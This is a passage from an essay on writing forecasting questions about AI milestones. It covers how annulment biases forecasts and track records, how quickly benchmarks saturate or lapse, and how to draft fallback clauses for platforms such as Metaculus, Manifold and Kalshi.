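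Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, give the general result. If a proper score is multiplied by a weight that depends on the outcome, the best report is each outcome's true probability times its weight, rescaled so that the total is one. For a yes/no question that may go unscored, the weights are the chances of scoring it after each answer:

best reported odds = true odds × P(scored | Yes) / P(scored | No)

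The reported probability matches the true chance only if the question is as likely to be annulled when the answer is Yes as when it is No, which is the condition in Manifold user dreev's rule of thumb for a fair cancellation. A market that refunds its traders has the same problem as a scoring platform. Someone who buys Yes at a price *x* gains 1 − *x* on a Yes, loses *x* on a No and gets *x* back on a cancellation, so the break-even price is again *a*/(*a* + *b*).

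dreev's example is a market on whether its creator would be happy with a virtual-reality headset, with a promise to cancel if the price convinces the creator not to buy one. A trader who thinks the headset is a waste of money can push the price down, but if that works, the creator doesn't buy it and the trader earns nothing. If the price recovers and the creator buys the headset and likes it, the trader loses. Sceptics therefore stay away, and the price stays too high.

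### Two invented examples

In the first invented example, a yes/no question asks whether an AI system will score above a threshold in a test's final round, several years away. Fast and slow progress are equally likely. Organisers are more likely to drop the test if progress is fast, because the test will have become too easy. At either pace, whether they drop it is independent of whether AI reaches the milestone. If they drop it, the platform annuls the question.

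| | Fast progress | Slow progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches the milestone | 80% | 10% | 45% |
| Organisers drop the test | 50% | 5% | 27.5% |
| Yes, and the question counts | 40% | 9.5% | 24.75% |
| No, and the question counts | 10% | 85.5% | 47.75% |

The true chance of a Yes is 45%, but the forecast with the best expected score is 24.75 ÷ 72.5, or about 34%. This is because annulment removes half of the fast-progress futures, where a Yes is likely, from the scoring.

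The gain from this adjustment is small. On the Baseline score, reporting 34% instead of an honest 45% raises a forecaster's expected score by about 2.6 points. Many forecasters may never make the calculation, so a reader who sees 34% on such a question can't tell whether it is a sincere estimate of the milestone or an adjusted one.

The error can also go the other way. In the second invented example, a question asks whether a program will win a yearly contest within ten years, and it resolves Yes as soon as one does. The win and the end of the contest occur independently, each at a constant rate of 0.1 a year. If the contest ends before a program wins, the platform annuls the question.

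The chance that the milestone arrives within ten years is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. The chance that it arrives within ten years and before the question is annulled is ½(1 − e^(−2)), or 43%. The question resolves No only if neither event happens in ten years, which has probability e^(−2), or 14%. Annulled questions aren't scored, so the best forecast is 43 ÷ (43 + 14), or about 76%.

A Yes needs the contest to survive only until a program wins, while a No needs it to survive the full ten years. Raising the rate at which contests end makes the gap wider, even though the milestone is no more likely:

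| Rate at which the contest ends | Chance of annulment | Best report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 a year | 0% | 63% |
| 0.05 a year | 26% | 70% |
| 0.1 a year | 43% | 76% |
| 0.2 a year | 63% | 86% |

Metaculus corrects for a similar asymmetry in timing. A question on whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030 can resolve Yes at any time but No only in 2030. If the platform averaged scores only over the days before the question resolved, forecasters could gain by forecasting nearly 100% at first and a lower figure later. Metaculus therefore scores the days between an early resolution and the scheduled closing date as zero, so each day's weight is fixed in advance. But an annulment sets the weight of the whole question afterwards, when people may already know a good deal about the answer.

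Which example fits better depends on how the question resolves. The first fits a question that needs a score from a particular future year, since researchers may have stopped running the test by then because systems do well on it. The second is closer to a contest that closes for lack of money, as the Loebner Prize did.

A reader can bound the error without knowing its direction. If *s* is the chance that the platform scores the question, and forecasters report *p* = P(Yes | scored), the true chance lies between *p* × *s* and *p* × *s* + (1 − *s*). In the dropped-test example, that range is 25% to 52%. For an ordinary question with an 8% risk of annulment, a forecast of 60% could mean a true chance anywhere from 55% to 63%, a difference that rarely matters. Theo Spears, another Manifold user, suggested opening a side market on whether the original market will be cancelled. dreev doubted that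 it would help traders much, but readers could use its price to estimate 1 − *s*.

### Forecasts about the administrators

The distortion is greatest when only one answer to a question can be scored. If nobody can establish a No, P(scored | No) is zero and the best forecast to submit is as close to 100% as the platform allows (99.9% on Metaculus). One such question asked whether any remaining customer of the failed exchange FTX would withdraw assets before 2023. Metaculus had no access to the details of withdrawals, so it might have been able to confirm a Yes but had no practical way to confirm a No, and it left the question unscored.

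Metaculus' policy of annulling such questions even after a clear Yes is meant to keep forecasters from profiting by predicting how administrators will handle them. It works only if administrators apply it even when the evidence for Yes is clear and forecasters are waiting for their points, which is when it will be least popular.

Date questions have more ways to go wrong when their condition can no longer be tested. In another invented case, a contest has closed, and a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that administrators will annul the question, a 30% chance that they will accept a substitute test that a program passed in 2025, and a 20% chance that they will leave the question to run past the last date on the scale. An annulled question is not scored, so the best report puts 60% on 2025 and 40% after the last date. If the forecaster then decides that the administrators are strict,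 and lowers the chance of a substitute to 10% and raises the chance of the question running on to 40%, the best report becomes 20% and 80%. The median has moved from 2025 to beyond the end of the scale without any news about AI.

The Loebner medal question may have collected forecasts of this kind. Its five forecasters put only 0.5% on a date after 2100. They could have done so because they didn't know the contest had stopped, or because they knew and expected an annulment unless somebody revived the prize. Metaculus scores an answer outside the range as a yes/no question about whether the answer falls outside it, so if the question had resolved as "later than 2100", the combined forecast would have scored ln 0.005, or about −5.3, compared with −0.7 for a forecast of 50%. Neither explanation accounts for the 10.4% they put on the first 26 days.

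The same doubt applies to the median on Metaculus' AGI question, to the extent that its conditions rely on tests nobody runs any more.

### How often questions go unscored

The most careful recent count is by Bosse and colleagues, who found three annulments in a hand-checked sample of 100 questions. They drew the sample at random from 1,499 questions that their AI system had selected from 14,073 drafts. The system had removed duplicates, and AI checkers had rejected any draft that fell short of the top rating for quality, clarity or ease of settling.

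To estimate the annulment rate, Bosse and colleagues assumed at the start that every possible rate was equally likely, which is equivalent to adding one annulled and one scored question to the sample. The estimate is 4 ÷ 102, or 3.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%. They compare it with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus and conclude that their system does at least as well as human question writers.

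That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the interval includes 8% and Bosse and colleagues don't explain how they arrived at the Metaculus figure. Their questions ran for about three months at most, while many on Metaculus run for years, which gives their sources more time to disappear. The two rates could therefore differ even if both sets of questions were equally well written.

The automatic resolver, a group of AI agents with web access, annulled five of the 1,499 questions, or 0.3%. At the rate found by hand, nearly 60 should have been annulled. On their own, the three copies of an agent based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro would have annulled none, because they tended to trust search results without checking that the criteria allowed the source. All five annulments came from Claude Opus 4.5, which Bosse and colleagues used only when the other agents disagreed. On a platform that settles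 questions this way, a low annulment rate may mean that lapsed sources are going unnoticed and that some of the scores are based on wrong answers.

The figures for AI questions are harder to interpret. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned questions on AI progress from Metaculus in 2019. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, reports that 69 of the 111 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Some of the other 42 were probably not yet due, since the longest ran for more than six years, but Prieto doesn't say how many. The share that came due but went unscored could therefore have been anywhere from zero to 38%.

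### What track records leave out

Platforms and researchers score forecasters only on questions that received an answer. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, in *Using Inferred Probabilities to Measure the Accuracy of Imprecise Forecasts*, point out that this restricts forecasting research to clearly defined events. If annulments were random, leaving out the annulled questions would only make the sample smaller, but it becomes a problem when the reason for annulment is related to the answer the question would have had.

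Of a thousand questions like the dropped-test example, about 725 would get an answer, and 34% of those would resolve Yes. The platform would annul the rest, and AI would have reached the milestone in 74% of them, which brings the rate to 45% across the thousand. A forecaster who reported 34% on every question would look perfectly calibrated, while one who reported the true rate of 45% would seem to have expected too much of AI.

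Selecting cases by outcome can even make a bad forecaster score better than a good one. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, typically about one unit from zero, and compared a forecaster who made the best use of the available information with an "extremist" whose forecasts were always 2.5 units too high. On a standard measure of error, where lower is better, the good forecaster averaged 0.46 and the extremist 2.05. On the highest 5% of outcomes alone, the good forecaster averaged 0.96 and the extremist 0.79. Selecting cases by forecast instead of by outcome does not cause this problem.

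Some filters depend on the outcome without appearing to. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* compares market prices with how often the events happened. It excludes cancelled markets, then drops those that lasted less than seven days or had fewer than three traders, which removes about a third of the rest. The seven-day rule measures a market's life up to its resolution. A month-long market on whether a company will release a model can therefore be dropped if the release comes on the third day, while an identical market that resolves No stays in. The rule removes quick successes, but the published description doesn't show how much this matters.

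For AI milestones, annulment most likely makes track records understate forecasters' pessimism about AI progress. Prieto found that Metaculus forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks, using only questions that had resolved. If fast progress also led organisers to drop some of the tests, the missing questions would include some of the worst underestimates. A test that closed because its sponsor left is not evidence about the forecasters' pessimism, and Prieto's data do not distinguish the two kinds of closure.

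A tournament held in 2022 shows how much a single question can matter. It collected forecasts from 169 people, some of them experts in the subjects covered and others "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential*, only 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes at the time of the review, mostly because the others were about later years. Four of the 38 were on AI performance:

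| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Result on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Result on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Result on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Forecasting Research Institute counted the gold-level scores of July 2025 as a gold medal. For the same milestone, Kalshi and Polymarket had required confirmation from the organisers of particular AI contests, who had not given it. If the institute had used a similar source and annulled the question for lack of confirmation, the superforecasters' average would have risen to 12.2% and the experts' to 30%. Both groups would have looked better at forecasting AI because their biggest miss would no longer have counted.

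## Choosing a test or institution that will last

A question writer can best prevent an annulment before the question opens, by naming a source likely to outlast the question. A few minutes of checking will rule out the worst sources.

### Checks before naming a source

For a contest, the writer should find out when it last took place and who pays for the next one. The Loebner Prize would have failed both checks in 2021. A contest that has survived a big AI success is more likely to last. In the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), held every two years, researchers predict the shapes of proteins and other large molecules before experimenters publish them. In 2020 many predictions for single proteins were about as accurate as experiments. This could have ended the contest, but the organisers moved to harder problems. For its 17th round, CASP (2026) chose categories in which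 current AI methods still do badly, such as how antibodies bind to their targets. A US government institute sponsors the work, and independent assessors judge the entries. Two of the founders are still among the five organisers, so a writer should ask who would succeed them, but CASP depends far less on one person than the Loebner Prize did.

A contest can also continue without strong entrants. *Best practices for question writing* describes a yearly contest for programs that play the video game Angry Birds. Few people were interested, and scores had fallen over the years. A forecast of when the first superhuman player would appear therefore depended on whether anyone with enough money and skill would enter, and hardly at all on the game's difficulty.

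Advice on designing good prizes can mislead people who write forecasting questions. Cohn's *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems* summarises principles that Shieber, an early critic of the Loebner Prize, later proposed. Two of them are that organisers should make an award only when somebody has earned it, and should follow the spirit of the rules over the letter. These are sensible for encouraging research, but forecasters need a regular event and rules whose application they can predict from the text. Shieber's other principles, which suit both purposes, call for an absolute standard, public results and a goal that is beyond current systems but not impossibly far.

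A source is safer if outsiders could repeat its measurement after its owner has gone. They would need stored copies of the questions, answers and scoring code, and the AI system that was tested. That system may be unavailable if it is a commercial model, because companies withdraw these, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) compares the dates of 5,242 papers with the retirement dates of the AI models they mention, and treats models with downloadable weights as never retiring. A question writer can do the same, since anyone can recheck a downloadable model's record years later. For a commercial model, the best substitute is a saved copy of its answers.

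The gap between the best score and the maximum gives a rough idea of how long a benchmark will keep telling systems apart. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises designing tests on which the leading models initially score 0.1% to 10%, and considers a test already obsolete if they start at 80%.

Faulty questions can lower a test's highest achievable score to well below 100%, as they did on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems that an OpenAI model had often failed. Engineers found serious flaws in 82 of them, or 16% of the whole test. That puts the highest achievable score at about 84%, 3 points above the best score at the time. Some measures have no maximum score. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recommends optimisation tasks, such as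 making a program run faster, because systems can keep improving after they beat the best human result.

The question writer should also ask who will publish the result, and whether they would still publish it if it were unremarkable. Deveci and Ataman (2025) collected the scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reported on 52 benchmarks in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*. Once a company's models did well on a benchmark, the company tended to use it less in later announcements or drop it. A question that needs a score from a particular future year should therefore not rely on developers' announcements. Metaculus recommends using numerical data that a reliable public source releases regularly. Another option is to use results from an outside group that runs the tests itself with the same documented settings for each model, as Epoch AI does for some benchmarks.

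Some owners may say in advance what would make them retire a test. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) cites an argument that every evaluation should come with such a statement. If there is one, the question writer can use it to judge whether the test might be retired before the question closes.

### How long benchmarks last

Most estimates of the time between a benchmark's release and its saturation are short and rough. Epoch AI puts it at one to three years. The host of Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* estimates months for most tests and a year or two for very good ones. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that experts wrote and cross-checked, lasted longer than most. It came out in late 2023, and the head of Epoch AI's benchmarking team dates its saturation to the winter of 2025. But AI systems saturated many of the tasks created for MirrorCode, which require rebuilding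 an existing program without seeing its code, before the benchmark was released.

A replacement test may not last any longer than the original. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified 18 months after publishing it and recommended the harder SWE-Bench Pro instead. Less than five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The leading models' scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

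Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, made a more systematic measurement. They chose 60 text benchmarks, mainly from developers' reports and highly cited papers, and calculated a saturation index for each:

1. Take the scores of the top five models and find the gap Δ between the first and the fifth.
2. Estimate the standard error of that gap, SE, which shows how large a difference chance alone could easily produce.
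3. Calculate *S* = exp(−(Δ/SE)²).

*S* is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with chance. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when *S* is at least 0.7, which means the gap is less than about 0.6 standard errors. By that standard, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated. The share was 42.9% for benchmarks released within the past two years and 54.5% for those more than five years old, but the rise with age was not statistically significant.

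The figure of 29 depends heavily on the second step. To stop very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of questions with its square root. As a result, a test of 10,000 questions with scores around 90% counts as saturated if five models are within 2.5 points of each other. With the full number of questions, they would have to be within 0.25 points. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of their five bands, although the order of the benchmarks hardly changed. The index also doesn't require scores near the maximum, so some of the 29 may be tests on which every leading model is stuck at a lower score.

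The share for old benchmarks looks too low if most tests saturate within three years, probably because the sample favours benchmarks that developers still report and that have fairly current leaderboards. It therefore misses many tests that saturated and fell out of use. Deveci and Ataman's data suggest faster turnover. Their 52 benchmarks include 27 on which at least one company's models had passed 80%, and 23 of the other 25 dated from 2024 or 2025.

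Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks written by experts held up better than others of a similar age. Larger tests also did better, but partly because the index gives the same gap more weight when a test has more questions. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, though this is weak evidence because the sample included only four private benchmarks.

Benchmarks could saturate quickly even before today's models. *SuperGLUE* scores passed human level within 18 months of the test's introduction, according to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026). Many benchmarks never saturate, though. A 2022 count, reproduced in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026), found results from three or more dates for only 1,935 of 3,765 benchmarks. A question about an obscure benchmark may be more likely to fail because people stop reporting results than because the benchmark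 saturates.

### Four sources over ten years

Suppose a question has four conditions, each with its own source, and each source independently has an 8% chance of lapsing every year. The rate is invented, and it is optimistic for a benchmark that must still rank the leading systems after ten years. One source survives ten years with probability 0.92¹⁰, or about 0.43. All four survive with probability 0.43⁴, or about 0.04.

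A fallback makes a large difference. If it supplies a usable replacement in 90% of lapses, an administrator can still judge one condition with probability 0.434 + 0.9 × 0.566 = 0.943, and all four with probability 0.943⁴, or about 0.79. This assumes that each replacement lasts for the rest of the ten years. If replacements also lapse at 8% a year, and the fallback works for 90% of those lapses too, the probability for all four is about 0.73.

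Real lapses are unlikely to be independent, because one burst of AI progress can saturate several tests at once. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected the scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks. Eight benchmarks had enough data to compare in pairs, and all 28 pairs were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.82. Much of this correlation arises because later models are better at almost everything. This should still worry a question writer, because the shared improvement brings several tests close to their maximum together. The evidence is indirect, since Krakauer measured scores and not lapses, and the benchmarks reached 90% at different times.

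The table shows how the answer changes with correlation and with the quality of the fallback:

| Assumption | Chance that all four conditions can be judged after ten years |
|---|---|
| Independent lapses, no fallback | 0.04 |
| About half of each source's risk comes from events that end all four, no fallback | 0.12 |
| All four always lapse together, no fallback | 0.43 |
| Independent lapses, fallback rescues 90% | 0.79 |
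| Independent lapses, fallback rescues 50% | 0.26 |

Correlated lapses help a question that needs all four sources, because the lapses are concentrated in fewer possible futures, but they hurt a question that needs only one. The chance that at least one source survives is 0.90 if they lapse independently and 0.43 if they always lapse together. Correlation also hurts a question with a fallback, since a fallback works only if it outlives the original source. A good fallback would fail for a different reason than the original, because another benchmark of the same type may have saturated at the same time, which could reduce a 90% rescue rate to something closer to 50%.

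### Comparing kinds of source

| Kind of source | Strength | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly contest | New tasks and outside judges each time | It loses its sponsor or strong entrants, or changes its categories |
| Fixed public dataset | Anyone can run it again | It saturates, or models learn the answers in training |
| Private test | Models are less likely to have seen the questions | Only the owner can run it, and the owner may stop |
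| Live scoreboard | The current record is quick to find | It closes, goes out of date or changes the tests it includes |
| Official statistic | It normally appears on schedule, however dull | It arrives late or changes definition, and few statistics measure AI |
| Company's statement about itself | It can cover things that outsiders can't measure | The company drops the measure or stops reporting it |
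| Panel's judgement | Members can deal with events that nobody foresaw | Members leave, disagree or take too long |

A fixed dataset suits a question about the first system to pass a threshold. A regularly published statistic or a contest that renews its tasks is usually safer for a question about a distant year, as long as it measures something close to the milestone.

Operators of live scoreboards don't always agree on which tests to include. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety announced that its dashboard would track that test as developers moved away from SWE-bench Verified. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' past code changes.

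Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, tried to build a measure that can outlive its parts. Their method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI has calculated from 39 benchmarks. It estimates a capability *C* for each model, and a difficulty *D* and slope α for each benchmark, so that the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

Epoch AI's index can move to a harder test when an old one saturates, because models that have taken both tests link the two. The index should therefore last longer than any single benchmark, but it still has only one publisher. Because Epoch AI estimates all the values together, new data could also change a model's past score, so a question that relies on the index should specify which release counts.

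Judging panels work best when they already exist for another purpose. In 2025 the official judges of the International Mathematical Olympiad marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' work. Epoch AI suggests doing the same with law reviews, short-story contests and best-paper awards at research conferences, which would continue even if interest in AI faded. Their organisers could still ban AI entries, which would leave a milestone question unanswered even if the contest continued.

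Metaculus advises against questions that depend on a person or group saying particular words, unless the words are formal or well-defined terms. One of its bad examples is "when will the losing candidate concede?" A public figure under pressure may choose vague words, and forecasters then argue over whether they count. "When will OpenAI's chief executive say that the company has built AGI?" would have the same weakness, and the person might also leave the job.

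Metaculus also advises against making one question depend on another, as its question about AGI and the silver Turing test does. It prefers writers to copy the criteria out in full, despite the repetition, because forecasters who reread them may notice an ambiguity. Copying them does not make their source any more likely to last, so the writer still has to check the source again.

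## Writing the fallback clause

Even a well-chosen source can lapse. In the invented ten-year example, a good fallback raised the chance of being able to judge all four conditions from about 4% to 79%. If a question has no fallback clause, Metaculus administrators look for a replacement, and forecasters have to guess which one they will pick. A useful clause has a trigger that anyone can check, a date, and a replacement.

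### The trigger

Existing fallback clauses often take effect when a source is "unavailable" or "no longer exists", but few sources end at a clear point. AISB never announced that the Loebner Prize was over. According to *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, a notice from a group that builds forecasting tools, two of the group's projects had not worked for some time before it moved to close them formally. A clause that waits for a formal closure could take effect years late or not at all.

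A fallback clause is easier to check if its trigger is an absence, such as a period with no announced winner. For the Alder Cup, an invented translation contest, the clause could begin "If the society announces no winner for 24 months", so that the contest could skip a year without triggering it. CASP, the protein-structure contest, takes place only every two years and would need a longer period, perhaps 36 months. The trigger should also cover a contest that continues but can no longer settle the question, for example because the society bans computer programs.

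The writer also has to decide whether results on the replacement test count if they came before the original contest lapsed. Suppose a program passes the replacement test in 2029 and the contest lapses in 2031. Unless the clause covers this, a date question could resolve as 2029, resolve as 2031 or stay open until there is another pass.

### A second named source

*"If the society takes down its results page, this question uses the winners listed in the national library's yearbook."*

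A fallback clause can name a second source, which is quick to check and needs no judgement. This fails if the second source depends on the first. A yearbook that reports a contest's results, for example, can't list a winner if nobody held the contest.

Metaculus used this kind of fallback in a question template from the pandemic. The sample question is about how many people would file for unemployment in the United States before 11 March 2021, with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics as the source. If that source becomes unavailable, "a published article by the New York Times will suffice", and if the answer is still unclear, the question resolves as Ambiguous.

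In the sample question, the weekly count of unemployment claims comes from the Labor Department's Employment and Training Administration, not the bureau. The bureau never became unavailable, so on a strict reading the newspaper clause would not apply, even though newspapers were reporting the count every week. The clause would also fail if the government stopped counting claims, because newspapers would have only economists' estimates to print. It works when the government has produced the figure but its own page is down.

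### "Or an equivalent test"

*"If the society stops holding the Alder Cup, a win in a comparable contest counts."*

This wording is short and can cover closures that nobody foresaw, but somebody has to decide what is comparable, usually after seeing which programs won.

Manifold's market on the Long Bets version of the Turing test accepts "an equivalent test if Longbets no longer exists". The test is part of a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. The clause does not cover the more likely problem that the website stays online but nobody organises the test. Traders would then have to rely on the moderators' agreement or on a cancellation.

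If Long Bets closed, traders would still have to argue about whether a five-minute study such as Jones and Bergen's was equivalent. The question writer can avoid most of that argument by listing the features that make a test equivalent, such as conversation length, number of judges and pass mark.

### A successor version or a rerun

*"If METR replaces its task set, this question uses the newest version for which METR has published a figure."*

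The successor usually comes from the same publisher and measures something similar, but it may be much harder or easier. There may also be no successor, as when OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk categories. A successor can also lapse quickly, as SWE-Bench Pro did when OpenAI stopped recommending it after less than five months. The question writer can require the two versions to be similar, for example that the publisher has scored at least five systems on both and that the scores differ by less than three points on average.

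*"If nobody has published a 2030 score by 1 March 2031, Epoch AI will run the test on the models then available and publish the results."*

When researchers lose interest in a saturated test, a rerun by a named body still answers the original question. The body has to agree in advance, and it needs money, the test's answers and access to the models. A contest with human judges is much more expensive to repeat than a benchmark.

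A fallback clause can have someone estimate the result if nobody runs the test. The Manifold market *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community* had such a clause. If no AI out-forecast the community, and no negative result appeared in the last quarter of 2025, the market would resolve to its creator's "subjective credence" that an existing AI could do so, given four months of one engineer's time. The creator promised not to bet, which removes one conflict of interest. Traders would still be predicting one person's opinion, and a credence near 50% would reward neither side much.

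### Resolution councils

*"If the society announces no winner for 24 months, the three people named below decide whether a program has reached the standard of a winning entry."*

A council can deal with unforeseen events, but forecasters must predict its members' opinions, and the members may leave.

Metaculus reserves its councils for questions it thinks could be in the top 1% on the site by impact. If a member is unavailable, Metaculus may choose a replacement, so the council can outlast its original members, but forecasters can't know in advance who the replacement will be.

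In 2019 Parallel Forecast, a small company run by Jacob Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber, set up a council that any forecasting project could use to settle questions about tests nobody had run. Suppose somebody had predicted in 2000 that by 2020 a program would learn to play the board game Othello better than any human only by playing against itself. The methods for this existed by 2020, but if nobody had built the program, the prediction would have counted as wrong. The council could instead have judged whether somebody could have built it. The council was also meant to compare results across different benchmarks and decide what vague terms meant.

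The AI Forecasting Resolution Council was to have at least five members with technical training in AI, who would meet about once a quarter, settle yes/no questions by majority vote, and pledge publicly to answer by a set date. It required projects to submit the exact wording of each request and to show forecasters the same wording. This limits the main danger of a council, that its members answer a slightly different question from the one people forecast on.

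It is unclear whether the council ever settled anything. Its first round was meant to last about a year, and the council appears to have ended not long after that. By 2023, people writing AI questions were again proposing such a council. A 2019 question that relied on the council for a verdict in 2030 would therefore need a second fallback.

### A default to No, or automatic annulment

*"If the society announces no winner for 24 months, this question resolves as No."*

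*"If the society announces no winner for 24 months, this question is annulled."*

A default to No and annulment are both easy to apply without outside help, so they suit the last step. A default to No also gives forecasters a score, but the forecast then combines the chance that AI reaches the milestone with the chance that the contest survives. Annulment protects forecasters from a bad score but distorts the forecast in another way.

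In the earlier example of a yearly contest, AI had a 63% chance of reaching the milestone within ten years. The best forecast was 76% with an annulment clause and would be 43% with a default to No. Neither forecast is a good estimate of AI's chances unless the reader knows which clause applies and corrects for it.

### A model leaderboard with real money on it

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard based on votes by people who compare answers from two unnamed models. Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026* pays out on the company whose model ranks first there on 31 December 2026. If the leaderboard is down then, the market stays open until it returns. If the leaderboard is permanently unavailable, the market resolves "based on another resolution source".

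The Arena leaderboard changed its name on 28 January 2026, according to its news page, and moved to a new address at the same time. Few traders would call that a lapse, because the same people run the same ranking. A permanent closure would be much harder to resolve. The clause sets no date after which an outage counts as permanent, so traders' money could be tied up indefinitely. It also doesn't name the other source, and a ranking based on benchmark scores could easily put a different company first. In late July, Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December* (2026) reproduced a related market with the same fallback wording.

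A sister market on the same leaderboard, Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31*, resolves as No if the leaderboard becomes permanently unavailable. After the same closure, the other market would use an unnamed substitute instead.

Neither clause covers a change in the ranking. The first market uses the ranking with "style control" off. When on, this setting adjusts for things like an answer's length and formatting. Another market, in Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December*, uses the ranking with the setting on. If Arena stopped offering the choice between the two, the site would still be available, but one of the markets would lose its ranking.

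Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* contract has the opposite weakness. The leaderboard's web address is not part of its binding terms, so the contract still works if the leaderboard moves. That was sensible, because an older Kalshi contract, *AISPIKE*, gave a different address. But both contracts name the source agency as LMSYS, the research group where the leaderboard began. According to LMArena, the project later left its academic home and raised money as a company. On a strict reading, the agency named in the contracts no longer publishes the ranking.

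If Kalshi can't determine a value, it decides the payouts itself. Under a rule it filed with its US regulator, Kalshi can divide the money fairly between the two sides or delay the deadline until data arrive. Dividing the money avoids the shortfall that refunds can cause, but traders don't know the split beforehand.

Kalshi has used a more predictable fallback for markets whose subject dies, settling them at the last price before the death. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* reports that Kalshi settled a market with about $21.7 million in trading this way, then moved in March 2026 to write the method into its rulebook. A question writer could do the same for a lapsed leaderboard, settling at the last price before a stated date.

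### Fixing the order

A question can have several fallbacks, but the clause should rank them. Suppose a question asks whether a program will score above 80% on a test that has since lapsed. A second source puts the best score at 83%, and the best score on the successor version is 74%. If the clause allows either, the person who picks the source can decide the answer, and forecasters who expect this will try to predict that person's preferences.

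A good fallback order starts with the source closest to the original. A second report of the same result comes first, followed by a successor version or a test that meets written conditions, then a rerun, and then a council. The last step should be a default to No or annulment, because it has to work even if everybody outside the platform has gone. Each step also needs a deadline, or an administrator could wait forever for a rerun that nobody is going to do. The clause should allow a move to the next step only when the previous one has produced no answer, not when people dislike the answer.

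Kalshi's terms for commodity price contracts include a layered fallback clause. If the named price provider "permanently ceases to publish" the price, Kalshi picks another provider from a list. If none publishes a comparable price, the rulebook applies. The order of these steps is fixed, but Kalshi chooses from the list "at its sole discretion". If two providers' prices fell on opposite sides of the contract's threshold, that choice would decide who got paid. Ranking the providers would remove the problem.

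### Detailed rules or stated principles

Something unforeseen can happen however carefully the writer orders the steps. In *Systematizing Epistemics*, David Manheim, a researcher who writes about forecasting, argues that question writers put too much effort into detailed rules and too little into principles for handling unforeseen events.

Manheim uses accounting as a comparison. American accounting relies on detailed rules, which are predictable but full of loopholes, and every new financial product can create more. International accounting relies more on principles such as consistency and honest disclosure, and on accountants to apply them. Principles adapt better to new cases, but they work only if people trust whoever applies them.

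Forecasters usually want clear rules, while the people who read forecasts want the answer to match the question's intent. In Manheim's example, a question meant to forecast COVID-19 cases ends up forecasting how fast governments could produce tests. Manheim also criticises the common fallback of using the old method's final value if a source is discontinued. This is unambiguous but can make the question worse, because that value may have little to do with what readers wanted to know. Manheim thinks "the best published estimate" may be more robust than a figure from one named source, even though somebody may have to arbitrate. The criteria should therefore explain the question's purpose and name the final decision-maker beforehand.

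One commenter replied that the harm from uncertain resolution outweighs the benefit of sometimes resolving "more correctly". They had become much less comfortable using Polymarket after it, in their view, changed the criteria of a market on the US election. They also doubted that an adaptive approach could work beyond a small group of like-minded people, since wording that is clear to one forecaster can be unclear to another.

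Manheim accepted part of this and proposed that intent should decide between readings when the wording is ambiguous, but should not override clear wording. That is a good rule, but it doesn't answer the commenter's last point, because people must first agree on whether the wording is ambiguous. Steptoe's *It's Not on the House* describes a case where two platforms could not agree. The rapper Cardi B danced and mouthed the words in the 2026 Super Bowl halftime show without audibly singing. Polymarket decided that this was a performance, while Kalshi read its own terms more narrowly.

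For lapsed sources, rules and principles suit different parts of the clause. Forecasters need rules for the trigger, the dates and the order, because these determine which event they are forecasting. Principles are more useful to a council, which acts only when the rules don't settle the question. Forecasters then know the question's purpose and who will apply it, even if they can't know what the council will decide.

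### The Loebner question, redrafted

This version of the 2021 Metaculus question is for a writer who cares about the ability and not the medal:

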